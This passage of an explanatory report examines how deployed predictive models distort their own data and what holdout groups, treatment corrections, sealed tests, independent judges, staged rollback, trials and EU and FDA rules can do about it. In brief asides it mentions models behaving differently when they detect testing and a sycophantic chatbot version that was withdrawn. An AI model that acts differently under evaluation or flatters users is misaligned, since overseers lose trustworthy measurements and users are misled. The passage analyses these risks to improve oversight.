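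The researchers work this out for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. An existing score helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the holdout group is about 10,300 women, or 2.6% of the total. A second method gives about 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. The researchers estimate that going without the score would lead to roughly 16 to 32 more cases among the held-out women, while using it would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases among the others. These figures come from published averages and synthetic data, and nobody has tested the plan on patients.

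Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, in a large enough population, using a holdout group leads to less harm than either never updating the score or retraining it on everyone. Under those two policies, the excess harm (the harm that a perfect score would have prevented) grows in proportion to the number of patients, *N*. With a well-chosen holdout group and more frequent updates as the population grows, it grows in proportion to *N*^(2/3), so a population 1,000 times as large has 100 times the excess harm, or a tenth as much per patient. The proof assumes that true risks change gradually and that a more accurate score always does more good.

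The researchers accept that in some settings a hospital should not have a holdout group, because that would withhold a useful tool from patients, but they argue that without one the errors affect everybody. Their argument is strongest for mild conditions that doctors already recognise well.

A holdout group can fail if doctors learn how the score works and apply the same reasoning to held-out patients. Assigning separate doctors to the two groups would help. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout group, because their doctors may have had reasons for not treating them. A holdout group also provides little information about small minorities. If a minority makes up 1% of pregnancies, the pre-eclampsia holdout group would include only about 100 of its members, with two or three cases among them.

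A lender could use the same idea by accepting a random sample of the people its model would refuse. In the earlier loan example, the share of good applicants could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. If the lender lends to a random 100 of the 400 people the model rejected and 80 repay, the range narrows to about 86% to 92%, but the lender bears the losses on the 20 loans that default.

Meta's experiment with hearts included a short-lived control of this kind, a candidate that gave no weight to users' predicted reactions. Comparing it with the others exposed the extra goodbyes. To see an effect that builds up over versions, a company would have to keep such a control for many releases and train each new version of the control without the other users' reactions.

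### Correcting for the treatment a model prompts

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object that withholding predictions becomes harder to justify once a tool is part of normal care. They propose estimating what would have happened to patients without the tool, which exposes the loop's effect on measured accuracy without withholding predictions from any patient.

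Uncorrected performance figures can be very misleading. Researchers took a published model that predicts when hospital patients will get worse and changed the records as if doctors had responded to its alerts. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, worse than guessing, although the model had not changed. Treatment had kept flagged patients from getting worse, so the patients who still got worse were mostly people the model had rated as low-risk.

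To correct for this, the method estimates the model's own effect on patients:

*E* = (*e*₁ × *t*₁) − (*e*₀ × *t*₀).

Here *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the shares of patients treated before and after the model's release, and *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the average effects of treatment on those patients' risk. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 5% to 10%. The model then prevents 15 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. If it flags 100 of those 1,000 patients and 25 still get worse, it seems to be right 25% of the time. Counting the 15 prevented outcomes as correct flags raises that to 40%.

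The researchers tested the correction on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated doctors. Without the correction, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points. With the correction, it stayed close to the true value.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. In the example, an error of 10 points in that estimate would shift the corrected 40% by 5 points. Estimates based on hospital records can easily be that far off, because doctors often treat patients for reasons that nobody writes down. The error in the corrected figure nearly disappears if the hospital cannot treat more people than before, for instance because its intensive-care beds are always full.

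The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with one prediction per patient, and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. Within those limits, it could stop a hospital from switching off or retraining a model that works. No hospital trial has tested it yet.

### Recommenders tested over repeated retraining

Researchers have tested more remedies under feedback in recommender systems than in any other product. For their 2025 review, Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 records for methods that reduce bias in systems that retrain on their own results. Only 24 studies tested a method over repeated retraining or on live users, and 22 of those concerned recommenders. Of the 24, fourteen used simulations, seven used A/B tests and three used both. The reviewers excluded papers for several reasons, so the other 323 records do not all describe failed or untested remedies.

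Most of the 24 methods change how the model is trained. Some give less weight to clicks an item received only because it appeared at the top of the list, and others penalise the model for favouring popular items.

The studies provide less evidence about harm than their number suggests, because thirteen measured only performance, such as how often people clicked. Four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Six of the seven studies that relied entirely on A/B tests measured only performance. A method that raises clicks may have corrected a bias, but the loop was already strengthening clicks as a proxy.

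Repeated testing matters because a correction can work at first and then fail. The review cites simulations by Akpinar and colleagues in which this happened to fairness corrections in a social network's recommendations. The review does not rank the 24 methods because the studies used different simulators and metrics. Some amplification is useful. A loop that makes a good song popular helps listeners, and a correction that treats every popular song as a product of bias would make the recommendations worse.

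### Sealed tests and unrelated judges

A *sealed test* is one that the people who train and choose the candidates never see. It acts on selection and has some experimental support. Kaggle's contests, which keep part of their test data secret, showed little overfitting, and in Wyllie's chains of classifiers the decline showed up only when measured against the original labels.

Someone outside the development team has to write sealed tests and keep them secret, and each result reveals a little about them. Even if the developer learns only "pass" or "fail", 20 results are enough in principle to identify one candidate among a million. Sealed tests also cannot stop a harmful trait from growing if their tasks reward it, and a model may behave differently once it detects that it is being tested.

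Disclosing how many variants were tested takes almost no effort and lets outsiders judge how much luck may have contributed to a score. On a test of 500 tasks, a single model that scores about 3 points above a fixed target probably didn't do so by chance. If the model is the best of 27 variants, a cautious correction raises that threshold to about 5 points. LMArena has tried something similar by marking a score as provisional when a provider has tested more than ten variants at once. But outsiders usually have to trust the company's number, and a company that updates its model every five hours would have to decide what counts as a variant.

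Using judges from unrelated model families affects both the rewards and the grading. In the preference-leakage experiment by Li's group, the judge's favouritism towards the student model almost disappeared when the judge was only distantly related to the student's teacher. This supports choosing a judge with few ties to the model it evaluates, but it does not show that such a judge's verdicts are correct.

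A developer can check whether two judges make the same errors by testing them on cases that people have already decided. Suppose people have found 500 faulty web forms, and each judge misses 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 20 of the same forms. If both miss 60 of the same forms, their errors overlap far more than chance would predict, and adding the second judge reduces the number of missed faults only from 100 to 60. The developer has to pay for the human labels and may also have to show unreleased work to a competitor's model.

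### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. Companies already run A/B tests, which serve as a small first stage. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o shows that a rollback can work for hundreds of millions of users, but also that a small first stage does not stop a harmful version that users like.

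When a failure is rare, a small first release stage reduces the number of people affected between the first complaint and the company's response. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, fails in 1 of every 100,000, and only one affected person in a hundred complains. On average, 100 people are affected before the first complaint, whether the company releases the version to everyone or to 1% of users. This takes a day at full release and 100 days in the 1% stage. If the company then needs three days to respond, the failure affects another 300 people at full release but only three in the 1% stage.

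A 100-day stage would last longer than most versions stay in use, and a company that expands a release after a week would probably receive no reports of the failure. Staged release therefore works best for failures that are common or that software can count.

The loop continues after a company restores the old weights if the withdrawn version's conversations stay in the training data. A thorough rollback would also remove those conversations, the ratings they received and any synthetic examples the version wrote. The company can do this only if it recorded which version produced each conversation and example.

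### Trials and forecasts for each treatment

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals or wards use a model, then compare what happens to the patients in each group. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials because the trials directly measure the model's effect on patients, whereas a harmful model can score well on an accuracy test. Randomising whole wards also stops doctors from applying what they learn from the model's forecasts for some patients to others in the comparison group.

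A trial would need about 400 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the fall in survival at the imaginary cancer centre, from 50% to 40%. It would need more if it randomised whole centres, because patients at the same centre tend to have similar results. With 50 patients per centre and a modest correlation between their results (0.02), it would need about 16 centres in each group.

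A trial can take several years, and by the end the model or the patients may have changed. The results also may not apply to other hospitals. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore consider trials impractical for models that change continually. They report no trial results, so they argue from the design's general strengths.

Another recommendation is *prediction under intervention*, which gives the doctor a survival forecast for each possible treatment instead of a single forecast. A transplant patient with lung failure would have one forecast with ECMO and another without it. Retraining would then no longer treat deaths among patients from whom ECMO was withheld as evidence that similar patients would die even with it.

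The best data for such a model come from randomised trials, but ordinary records can also serve if the developer adjusts for the reasons doctors chose each treatment. For example, if one in ten similar patients received ECMO, the analysis can count each treated patient ten times. The method fails if the loop has already led the hospital to refuse ECMO to every transplant patient, because the records then contain no treated transplant patients to count. Balcarcel and colleagues say the method still needs testing at scale.

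### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no test. It is unclear whether "continue to learn" covers a model that stays fixed between releases while its developer trains a successor on its outputs.

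The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by amending the Act in July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates. For stand-alone systems with certain uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

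Developers of high-risk systems will also have to collect and review experience from actual use. *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires them to base this on a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The site's explanatory text says monitoring should include, where relevant, how the system interacts with other AI systems. That could help find hidden loops, such as two hospital models that spoil each other's data.

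The feedback-loop rule in Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover most commercial chatbots. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes the duties in Article 15 from those for general-purpose models in Article 55, which has no equivalent rule. ChatGPT, Meta's AI characters and Cursor's Composer are not high-risk systems in their ordinary uses, but a company that used a chatbot to screen job applicants could bring that use under Article 15.

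The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device's AI before the manufacturer makes them. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

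Haidar-Wehbe's group had warned that an earlier version of this approach could let biases caused by updating go undetected. How much a plan catches depends largely on what it measures. A plan that only required the AUC to stay above a limit would have let the imaginary cancer centre keep its harmful model. Requiring a holdout group, or a comparison with all earlier versions, could catch more. General chatbots not marketed as medical devices are also outside this system, even when people ask them about their symptoms.

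### The cost of waiting

Every check delays some good updates, and in medicine a delay can lead to deaths. Leaving a model unchanged is also unsafe. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) explains that hospital models lose accuracy as patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

Feng's simulations give an idea of the downside. In one, a manufacturer retrained diagnostic software on a growing set of data, so its updates usually improved the software. The table shows how many sick patients the software would have detected under each policy, out of 1,000 spread evenly over the 40 rounds.

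| Policy | Patients detected |
|---|---|
| Approve every update | 922 |
| Compare with the last version | 840 |
| Compare with every approved version | 825 |
| Never update | 574 |

The objection holds in this case because the strictest check missed 97 patients whom immediate approval would have found. But waiting for any statistical evidence accounted for 82 of those, and the stricter comparison for only 15. Never updating was far worse than any of the checks. By the end of the run, the checked software's detection rate was about 95%, compared with 96% for the software whose updates were all approved.

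When the proposed updates gradually got worse, approving all of them eventually produced software no better than guessing. A regulator does not know in advance what kind of updates a manufacturer will propose, so approving everything risks a much larger loss than the delay it avoids.

Some remedies hardly delay updates. In the pre-eclampsia example, 97% of the women would still benefit from the latest score. A company can release a fix for a known danger to a small group immediately, while testing a change to the reward signal for longer. Davis and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring that triggers an update when accuracy falls, instead of waiting for users to complain. In a hospital where doctors act on the predictions, that monitoring would need a correction like Ansari's. Without one, it could trigger unnecessary retraining, because the model looks less accurate when doctors prevent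 the outcomes it predicted.
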